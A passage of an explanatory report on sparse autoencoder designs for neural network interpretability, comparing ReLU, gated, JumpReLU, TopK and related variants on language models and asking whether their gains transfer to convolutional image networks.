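# Do sparse autoencoder improvements from language models hold on convolutional vision networks?

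## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it reads in a vision network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It converts the outputs of one of the larger network's layers, called activations, into a longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activations from the few that are not. Researchers hope that each entry in the list will stand for something a person can name, like a curve at a particular angle or a passage of Korean. They have mostly used SAEs on language models, and in 2024 three redesigns (gated, JumpReLU and TopK) rebuilt language model activations more accurately than the original design. Researchers have studied SAEs much less on convolutional networks, which are image models that slide small learned filters across a picture, and improvements on text may not carry over to them.

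### Neurons, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A neuron is one entry in this list. Some neurons track a single property of the input, such as the neurons that fire for curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. Others are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

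One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by using slightly overlapping directions in the space of activations, one for each feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference is tolerable only if few features are active at once.

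In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported groups of polysemantic neurons in a real language model that jointly pick out compound terms such as "social security", and tentatively described this as the first example of superposition in such a model.

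Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues work through a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Their argument depends on the cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual loss for image classifiers, so the cat-and-car neuron could result from either superposition or this effect of the loss.

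### The ReLU design, with an example

If features are overlapping directions, recovering them means finding a set of directions such that any activation vector can be rebuilt from just a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that this is the old problem of sparse dictionary learning. Some of the older tools for it were first used on images. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2013), Makhzani and Frey described an autoencoder that computes all its hidden units, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. They trained it on handwritten digits, photographs of toys and 8 by 8 patches of natural images.

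Makhzani and Frey also had a problem that persists in the field today. When they trained with k = 15 from the start, some hidden units never had activations among the k largest, so they never learned anything. To avoid this, they started at k = 100 and lowered it gradually over the first half of training. The TopK SAE of 2024 uses the same selection rule, so one of the three redesigns was tried on images a decade before it was tried on a large language model. This is limited evidence that the redesign works on vision networks, because the inputs in 2013 were pixels, and Makhzani and Frey wanted better inputs for a classifier rather than a way to interpret another network.

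The original design for that second job is the ReLU SAE. For an activation vector x it computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where W is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. There are normally several times more latents than there are numbers in x. Training minimises the loss

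‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

in which the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. The lengths of the decoder columns need some control, or training could shrink z, lengthen D to compensate, and escape the penalty; Bricken and colleagues keep every direction at length one.

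A two-dimensional example with three dictionary directions shows the mechanism. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, and the offsets are zero. Suppose the network represents a single feature with strength 2 along d₂, so that x = (−1, 1.73). Both neurons are non-zero, and neither alone identifies the feature. The dot products are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into z = (0, 2, 0), so only one latent is active, and 2d₂ reconstructs x exactly.

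If features d₁ and d₂ are both present with strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE activates the right two latents but gives each half its proper value. This is interference again, which is why the method needs features that rarely occur together.

The penalty makes a trained ReLU SAE systematically underestimate its latents. In the single-feature example with λ = 0.2, the exact latent value of 2 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 0.4, for a loss of 0.4. A value of 1.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.38, for a loss of 0.39, which is lower even though the value is slightly wrong. This bias is called shrinkage, and the 2024 redesigns were meant to remove it.

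### One training example in each kind of network

An SAE processes one vector at a time. How much of the input that vector covers depends on the network.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token through its layers. Each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is usually called the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). One token's vector at one layer is one training example for the autoencoder, so a document of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand examples. Bricken and colleagues used the activations of the 512 neurons inside a layer instead of the residual stream, but they also took one vector per token, for a total of 8 billion.

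A vision transformer has the same architecture but processes square image patches instead of words. Many such models add a class token, an extra vector that collects information about the whole picture. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) train on randomly sampled patch tokens, after subtracting the mean vector and scaling each example to length one. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) use only the class token. Patch tokens provide far more training data. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, yields about 1.28 million class tokens, one per training image. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) divide each image into 14 by 14 patches and get more than 250 million patch tokens from ImageNet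 in one pass.

A convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels, where each channel records how strongly one filter responded at each place. The values of all the channels at one cell of the height-by-width grid form a vector that describes what the network detected around that place. Such a cell is called a spatial position, and it is the closest thing a convolutional network has to a patch token. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies an SAE to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional classifier. The network's last stage produces 768 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, so each image supplies 49 vectors of 768 numbers. The SAE uses one dictionary for all 49 and receives no information about which cell a vector came from.

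Some SAEs are trained on only a sample of positions. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) drew ten positions per image from the network's early layers. Most positions in these layers produce small activations, for instance on plain backgrounds, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations to save computing time. As a result, the SAE fits positions with large activations better than those with small ones, and its average error depends on the mix of the two in the test set.

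The SAEs found features that were not apparent from single neurons. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's SAE split it mainly into one latent for each orientation and a leftover latent that responded to both. The leftover latent weakened as the L1 penalty rose. Other latents responded to curves at angles that no known neuron covered. Gorton presents these as examples in an early report, not as a systematic survey.

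*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) interprets the same curve detectors differently. According to the paper, the network represents orientation as one continuous loop, which an SAE splits into many pieces because each latent can have only one direction. A method that allows one unit to occupy a small subspace recovered the whole loop in a single block. If many visual features have this shape, a better SAE of any design would still split them, only more effectively. That would limit what we can learn about a convolutional network from a good reconstruction score, although the score would still be a fair basis for comparing designs.

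The other option is to pool before applying the SAE. Many convolutional classifiers average their last grid into one vector per image just before the final decision, and *SALVE* (2025) trains its SAE on that vector, which has 512 numbers in ResNet-18. Olson and colleagues use the term "class embedding" for their ResNet too, presumably meaning the pooled vector, since a ResNet has no class token. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) instead applies a gated SAE at every position and then averages the latents.

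Whether activations are pooled before or after encoding matters for any comparison. A photograph of a dog on a beach puts dog and sand into the same pooled vector, while many single positions contain only one of them. With 32 active latents per encoded vector, the image has 32 if it is pooled first and up to 1,568 if each position on a 7 by 7 grid is encoded separately.

### The measures and the question

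L0 is the number of latents active on one input, usually averaged over many inputs. It is a better measure for comparing papers than λ, because the effect of λ depends on how each paper scales its loss. Stevens and colleagues sum the squared errors and the latent values, as in the loss above, while Sharma averages the squared errors over 768 numbers and the latent values over 8,192 latents. Sharma's λ of 0.01 therefore corresponds to roughly 0.0009 in the summed form.

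Raw squared reconstruction error depends on how large a layer's activations are, so it can't be compared across networks. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the total squared error by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Explained variance, or R², is 1 minus FVU. Sharma reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on ConvNeXt, which is an FVU of 0.0022.

An FVU figure means little without the corresponding L0. An SAE with 1,536 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each of 768 neurons, can copy any activation vector perfectly with at most 768 of them active, but we would learn nothing from it. FVU also depends on the choice of mean. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* centres activations within each image, which removes differences between images that a dataset-wide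 mean would leave in, so its FVU is not directly comparable with Sharma's.

Dead latents never fire, or almost never. They are the modern form of the idle units of 2013, and they reduce the effective size of the dictionary. If half of its 16,000 latents are dead, it effectively has 8,000. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the dead latents' encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

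Stability measures whether two training runs produce the same directions. Fel and colleagues pair each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then average the similarity over the pairs. Identical dictionaries score 1. They interpret a score near 0.5 as a sign that about half the concepts reappear in a second run while the rest are new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5.

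Brzozowski and Chung (2026) add two warnings in *Ablating Archetypes*. First, runs that start from the same initial dictionary agree before any training, and Brzozowski and Chung attribute the high stability of the design Fel and colleagues proposed to this. Second, activations that are centred far from zero make all directions look alike. The average cosine similarity between cluster centres computed from DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, fell from 0.298 to about zero when they subtracted the mean.

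This report asks whether a redesigned SAE beats the ReLU SAE by as much on a convolutional network as on a language model, at equal L0 and equal dictionary size. Both must be equal because extra active latents or a larger dictionary will usually improve reconstruction whatever the design. One trained SAE per design is too few for this comparison, so researchers need to train each design at several sparsity levels and compare the lowest error it reaches at each. Plotting these errors against sparsity gives a curve called the reconstruction-sparsity frontier.

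Whether a redesign helps "by as much" on both networks depends on whether we compare absolute or proportional drops in error. If a redesign lowers FVU from 0.20 to 0.15 on a language model and from 0.020 to 0.015 on a convolutional network, the absolute drop is a tenth as large on the convolutional network, but the redesign removes a quarter of the ReLU SAE's error on both. The proportional drop is the fairer measure, because activations that are easy to reconstruct leave any new design little error to remove.

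## How the gated, JumpReLU and TopK designs work and what they gained on language models

The gated, JumpReLU and TopK designs make an SAE sparse without the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. On language models, all three reconstruct activations better than the ReLU SAE, but removing shrinkage explains only part of the improvement.

### Shrinkage in one dimension

Consider an SAE with one latent, whose direction has length one, and an activation that lies along that direction with strength x. If the latent takes the value z, the squared error is (x − z)² and the penalty is λz, so training minimises

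(x − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = x − λ/2

With x = 2 and λ = 1, the best value is 1.5. When x is below λ/2, the formula gives a negative number, so the best value a latent can take is 0.

Every active latent loses the same amount, λ/2, so weak latents lose proportionally more. With λ = 1, a latent that should be 2 loses a quarter of its value and one that should be 0.6 loses five sixths. Multiplying all the latents by the same constant can't correct both values. A latent also stays off when its value should be below λ/2, so making the SAE sparser requires raising λ, which increases the shrinkage.

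*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by calculating the number by which an SAE's reconstructions must be divided to minimise the error. A value of 1 means no shrinkage. For ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, a Google language model with about 7 billion parameters, the value at layer 20 was 0.87 at an L0 of 46 and 0.77 at an L0 of 10.

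### Why a threshold helps

Interference from other features causes a further problem for the ReLU SAE, which the same paper illustrates with a toy case. The encoder detects a feature from the projection of the activation onto one direction. In the toy case, interference makes this projection follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is off, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is on.

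A ReLU latent outputs zero up to a threshold, and above it a multiple of the distance from the threshold. The threshold therefore determines both when the latent fires and the point from which strength is measured. With a threshold of 0, the strength is correct, but the latent fires on half of all inputs that lack the feature. With a threshold of 1, it fires on only 16% of those inputs and misses only 2% of inputs that have the feature, but a projection of 2 produces an output of 1. Doubling the output corrects that case but gives wrong values for others, since a projection of 1.5 produces 1 and a projection of 3 produces 4.

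The JumpReLU function avoids the compromise by outputting zero when the projection is at or below the threshold and the full projection when it is above. With a threshold of 1, it has the same rates of false alarms and misses as the ReLU latent, but it leaves projections of 1.5, 2 and 3 unchanged.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that they never tested this toy model and that it "could be totally off". Its feature is present half the time, far too often to be realistic. If the feature were rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of the latent's firings. The threshold would then have to rise, which would make a ReLU latent less accurate. JumpReLU's benefit also depends on the noise. If the projection were never positive when the feature was absent, a ReLU latent with a threshold of 0 would make no mistakes, so a JumpReLU latent could not improve on it.

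### The gated SAE

The gated SAE has two paths in its encoder, one to decide which latents fire and one to decide how strongly. For latent i, with wᵢ as its row of the encoder matrix, the two paths compute

pᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

mᵢ = ReLU(exp(rᵢ) wᵢ · (x − b) + c′ᵢ)

and the latent's value is mᵢ if pᵢ is above zero, and zero otherwise. Both paths use the same direction wᵢ. They differ only in a scaling factor exp(rᵢ) and an offset c′ᵢ, so the design adds just two learned numbers per latent. With this sharing, the two paths are mathematically equivalent to a single encoder followed by a JumpReLU function whose threshold is c′ᵢ − exp(rᵢ)cᵢ.

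Training the first path is awkward. A gate is either open or closed, and a tiny change in its weights almost never flips it, so gradient descent gets no signal from the gate's output. The loss works around this by using the numbers pᵢ directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(p)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gating path only, so it does not shrink the magnitudes. With only these two terms, training would only close the gates, so the third term penalizes the error in x̂′, the reconstruction the decoder produces from the positive values of p. The L1 penalty does shrink these values, but the finished SAE uses them only to decide which latents are on.

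The decoder that computes x̂′ is a frozen copy, so the shrunken values cannot influence the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it on GELU-1L, a single-layer language model, reconstruction got worse. Giving the two paths separate directions was also slightly harmful, despite the extra parameters.

They also tested whether the gated SAE's advantage came from fixing shrinkage. They took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE, so the rest had to come from better encoder or decoder directions.

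Another of their experiments suggests that the encoder matters more. They discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to find a good small set of latents for each activation. With this search, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary. Much of the gated SAE's advantage therefore seems to come from its encoder picking latents better. The comparison is a little uneven, because the best ReLU dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99 and the best gated one from an SAE with a much lower L0.

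### The JumpReLU SAE

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, simplified the design a few months later. They dropped the gating path and gave each latent a threshold θᵢ to learn directly. If pᵢ is the encoder's output for latent i before any activation function, then zᵢ equals pᵢ when pᵢ is above θᵢ and zero otherwise. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the L0 of a single input. An active latent costs λ however large it is, so the penalty gives no reason to make it smaller. In the one-dimensional case, the SAE can set z = x and pay λ, or set z = 0 and pay x². It does best to keep the exact value whenever x is above √λ. With x = 2 and λ = 1, it keeps 2 at a loss of 1, where switching off would cost 4.

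The gradient again makes training difficult. For a single input, a small change in θᵢ normally changes neither the number of active latents nor the reconstruction, so the slope of the loss is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because raising θᵢ slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs where pᵢ was just above θᵢ. On each of those inputs, the sparsity penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error rises by the amount the latent had reduced it.

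The slope of the average loss is therefore the difference between the typical error reduction at the threshold and λ, multiplied by the density of inputs there. The training method estimates this slope using only the inputs in each batch for which pᵢ lies in a narrow window around θᵢ. It lowers the threshold if the latent reduces the error by more than λ on these inputs, and raises it if the reduction is smaller. This is a form of straight-through estimator, a substitute gradient that lets a network train through a step function. The other weights learn from the reconstruction error alone.

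The width of the window is a new setting. A narrow window contains few inputs and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes inputs too far from the threshold to be informative. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on 0.001, after scaling the activations so that their mean squared length was one, and found that this worked across language models, layers and sites. Anyone applying the design to another kind of network would need to recheck the setting before attributing a poor result to the design.

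### TopK and its variants

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which first circulated in 2024, brought back Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k largest latents:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

The TopK loss is ‖x − x̂‖², with no sparsity penalty and therefore no shrinkage. L0 is fixed at k, so a researcher who wants 32 active latents sets k to 32. With an L1 penalty, they would have to train SAEs at several values of λ and measure the L0 of each. Gao and colleagues note that TopK amounts to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes for each input so that exactly k latents pass.

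Dead latents were a problem again, as they had been in 2013. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. To reduce this, they initialized each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error e = x − x̂ left by the live ones. A latent counts as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Typically, the 512 dead latents with the largest values produce an estimate ê of the error, and ‖e − ê‖² is added to the training loss with a weight of 1/32. This second loss adds about 10% to the compute. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations, only 7% of the latents were dead.

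The second loss is not essential to TopK. If a study uses it to reduce dead latents in its TopK SAE but gives its ReLU SAE no remedy, the comparison mixes the effect of TopK with the effect of the loss. Gao and colleagues gave their ReLU and gated SAEs their own remedies, and those SAEs generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

TopK also uses k latents on every input, however simple or complicated. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs. One of their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and it used very few on the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. After training, they replaced the batch selection with a fixed threshold so that the result for one input would not depend on the others. They set the threshold by taking the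 smallest value kept in each batch and averaging across batches. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all its latents.

The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss instead of the selection rule. It orders its latents and trains several nested groups, such as the first 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, to each reconstruct the activation on their own. Training minimizes the sum of the groups' errors.

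The reason is a side effect of sparsity called feature absorption. An SAE with a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent needs both to describe a pig. If it puts the mammal part into the "pig" latent, it needs only that one, but the "mammal" latent then fires for every mammal except pigs, which makes it an unreliable mammal detector. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest group has too few latents for anything as specific as pigs, so its general latents have to fire for pigs too.

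### Reconstruction results on language models

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they used the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. A gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute to train, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents.

Their main measure was how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The gated SAEs did better than ReLU SAEs at every site in Pythia and at all but one of the residual stream and MLP sites in Gemma. At many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same result. At layer 20 of Gemma, a gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 did as well as a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 27.8.

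The table below compares SAEs of similar L0 on Gemma's residual stream. It shows how much each SAE raised the model's prediction loss above its normal 2.54, and how many of its latents were not dead.

| Layer | L0, ReLU | L0, gated | Rise in loss, ReLU | Rise in loss, gated | Live latents, ReLU | Live latents, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 76,000 | 129,000 |
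| 13 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 128,000 | 130,000 |
| 20 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 174,000 | 129,000 |
| 27 | 27.6 | 25.9 | 5.25 | 1.46 | 3,300 | 42,000 |

The gated SAE removed about 70% of the added loss at layer 13 and about half at layer 20. The ReLU SAEs at these layers had about as many live latents or more, so a larger working dictionary can't explain the gain. At layers 6 and 27, a larger working dictionary might explain much of the gain. More than 98% of the ReLU SAE's latents at layer 27 were dead, so almost any method that kept more of them alive would have beaten it.

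Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise another objection to their own result. ReLU SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly, which count towards L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Deleting them after training would take little compute and might close some of the gap.

Gao and colleagues ran their comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, with 32,768 latents. At the same sparsity, TopK had lower squared error than ReLU and about the same as gated. The gap between TopK and ReLU widened as the number of latents increased. When they measured next-token prediction instead, TopK also beat gated. They found a similar pattern on GPT-4 but were less confident in those runs.

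They also tested for shrinkage in a second way. They kept each SAE's dictionary and its choice of active latents, and searched for the latent values that minimised the error. For ReLU SAEs the best values were higher on average than the encoder's, as the theory predicts, but for TopK they were not. Even with the best values, the ReLU SAEs closed only part of the gap. This agrees with the frozen-direction test on the gated SAE, so two teams with different designs found that some or most of the improvement has nothing to do with shrinkage.

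JumpReLU came next, in *Jumping Ahead*. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, again using residual stream, attention and MLP activations, at layers 9, 20 and 31. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs, and the paper calls them a "mild improvement" on existing methods. It included no ReLU SAE, so it doesn't show how much better JumpReLU is than the original design.

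Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with k at 16, 32 and 64. It outperformed TopK on both models. On GPT-2 small, it also had lower squared error and next-token loss than JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was lower than JumpReLU's at every k, but its next-token loss was lower only at k = 16.

The ranking of the newer designs thus changes with the model and the measure, but they outperform the ReLU SAE in every comparison that includes one. Since the ranking already varies between language models, a different ranking on convolutional networks would not mean that the improvements had failed to carry over. They would fail to carry over if the newer designs no longer outperformed ReLU SAEs.

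### Interpretability ratings

A lower error is only useful if people can still interpret the latents. For the gated SAE, twelve raters judged whether they could explain when latents from Pythia and Gemma fired, rating a total of 342 latents without knowing which design each came from. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The difference came mostly from the MLP outputs, where it was 0.40. On the residual stream it was slightly negative.

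In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents from JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. The three designs got similar ratings, but with 135 latents per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the share of interpretable latents. The researchers also had a language model write an explanation for each of 1,000 latents per SAE and then use it to predict when the latent would fire. The average accuracy of these predictions differed slightly between designs, but accuracy varied much more among latents within the same design.

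More latents fire on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in gated SAEs, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. However, they make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents.

Gao and colleagues got somewhat better results for TopK when they described each latent in GPT-2 small by short token patterns and checked how well the patterns predicted its firing. The share of firings that the patterns predicted was at least 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious weak firings, as the toy case would predict. The method can recognise only simple patterns, and it depends on text, so using it on images would require a substitute for the token patterns.

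### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored SAEs on eight measures, one of which was reconstruction. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The designs included those described above and p-annealing, which keeps the ReLU SAE's structure but changes its sparsity penalty during training.

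The reconstruction results, measured by next-token loss, matched the earlier ones. At an L0 below 100, the designs ranked, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of them performed about equally, but p-annealing and ReLU still did worse. A study that tested only dense SAEs could therefore find little difference among the newer designs even on a language model, but it should still find that ReLU is worse.

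Matryoshka was only fifth on reconstruction, but it led on five of the other measures, most clearly at an L0 between 40 and 200:

- absorption, which tests for the fault described above by checking whether the latents for a word's first letter fail on some words that start with it;
- sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent is enough to detect a known concept, such as the sentiment of a text;
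- RAVEL, which tests whether a change to some latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French;
- spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier that has confused profession with gender, and tests whether switching off a few latents removes the effect of gender;
- targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category.

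Matryoshka's margin was 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal, and it grew with dictionary size. Most designs got worse on both measures as the dictionary grew, presumably because general latents split into narrower ones. Matryoshka got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on spurious correlation removal.

The ReLU SAE did worse than all the other designs on reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. But with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, it had the best score on single-latent probing, and it did about as well as the others when Karvonen and colleagues used latents to suppress a model's knowledge of biology.

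Some of these measures proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of SAEBench's measures, partly by training SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. An SAE that recovered those features perfectly scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the standard setting had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones, and at larger settings the scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

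This removes two of Matryoshka's five leads. The remaining three are on single-latent sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. Sparse probing was so noisy in Chanin's tests that two SAEs scored once each had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, and Karvonen and colleagues themselves found that its scores fell in a narrow range. RAVEL's overall score was much steadier, but Chanin could not check it against known features. He did not test absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault and does not measure overall quality. The evidence for Matryoshka is therefore strongest on absorption and RAVEL.

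Matryoshka SAEs led on spurious correlation removal on one of the two language models but not on the other, Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. The reconstruction results were consistent across both models, and Chanin found that squared error distinguished SAEs more clearly than any of the measures meant to replace it. Reconstruction at equal L0 is the less interesting measure, but it is the most likely to give a clear comparison between language and vision.

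### The gains that could carry over

The redesigns produced four separate gains on language models, and a convolutional network might show some of them without the others.

- Less shrinkage. This follows from removing the L1 penalty on the latents' values, so it should occur on any network. How much it improves reconstruction depends on how strong a penalty the ReLU SAE needs there.
- Direct control of L0. TopK fixes it for each input and BatchTopK fixes the average during training. JumpReLU can aim for a chosen L0 if the loss penalises the distance from it. None of this depends on the kind of network, and it makes comparisons at equal L0 much easier to set up.
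- A better reconstruction-sparsity frontier. Shrinkage accounts for only part of this gain, and the rest comes from better directions and better choices of latents. Nothing in the formulas guarantees it, so researchers have to measure it on each kind of network.
- Better latents. The evidence for this is the weakest. Raters saw little difference between designs, and the clearest improvements are in absorption and RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues measured with spelling and facts about cities. A vision network would need equivalent tests built from images.

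## Three views on whether the gains should carry over

The first view, which I will call the penalty view, is that the redesigns helped because they removed a flaw in the ReLU SAE's loss. If so, they should help on any network with suitable activations. The second, the geometry view, is that they helped because they suit the way language models arrange concepts, in which case they may not help on a convolutional network. The third, the proxy view, is that reconstruction error is a poor guide to interpretability, so whether the gains carry over may not matter much.

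Nearly all the papers behind these three views are about language models or vision transformers, so applying the views to convolutional networks goes beyond the papers' claims.

### The penalty view

1. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage and gives researchers only indirect control of L0.
2. Both faults follow from the form of the loss, whatever the activations represent.
3. Interference also forces a ReLU latent to trade false alarms against accurate values, and any network that stores features in overlapping directions has interference.
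4. The gated, JumpReLU and TopK designs reduce or remove these faults.
5. They should therefore reconstruct better than the ReLU SAE on any activations that are sparse sums of directions, including those of a convolutional network.

The second premise is the best supported. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in the gated SAE paper that shrinkage is inherent to the Lasso, a 1996 regression method that uses the same penalty and is unrelated to language.

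Gao and colleagues found further evidence that a strong L1 penalty does harm. Training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and applying a TopK or JumpReLU rule afterwards sometimes worked better than training it with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity.

Both teams give reasons for this view, but neither applies it to convolutional networks. The gated SAE paper leaves models that handle both images and text to future work. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they are unsure how well results from Gemma 2 9B would transfer to models with even slightly different architectures or training. Their preliminary results on Pythia were very similar, but Pythia is also a family of language models.

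The main objection is that shrinkage explains only part of the gains on language models, so removing it elsewhere need not bring the rest.

Defenders of the penalty view can reply that the L1 penalty may also cause the rest of the gap. It acts throughout training, so it can push the SAE towards worse directions, and correcting the latents' values afterwards would not fix those directions. The gated SAE experiments support this, since reconstruction got worse when the penalised path could change the dictionary.

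This reply gives a reason to expect some gain on a convolutional network, but not a large gain. In the one-dimensional example, an active latent loses λ/2, which adds λ²/4 to the squared error. If a convolutional network needs only a fifth of the penalty that a language model needs to reach the same L0, with latents of the same size, its shrinkage error is a twenty-fifth as large. The penalty view could therefore be right about what causes the gains even if they are negligible on convolutional networks.

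### The geometry view

1. A latent can stand for one concept only if it fires on the activations that contain the concept and on few others.
2. The design of the encoder limits the shapes that a latent's firing region can take.
3. Concepts have different shapes in activation space, and the mix of shapes can differ between networks.
4. A design should therefore do well only on networks whose concepts fit its firing regions, and a ranking from language models may not hold on convolutional networks.

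In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) accept the first two premises and conclude that no single sparse autoencoder design is likely to be best everywhere. They also cite evidence that concepts within a network have different shapes. The claim that convolutional networks have a different mix of shapes from language models goes beyond their argument.

Their theory treats an encoder as a projection. The encoder first computes a vector p from the activation, as in p = W(x − b) + c, and then replaces p with the closest vector in a permitted set S:

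z = the member of S that minimises ‖z − p‖²

The designs differ in S. Suppose p = (3, 1, −2).

- For ReLU, S contains every vector with no negative entries, so z = (3, 1, 0).
- For TopK, S contains every vector with no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones. With k = 1, z = (3, 0, 0).
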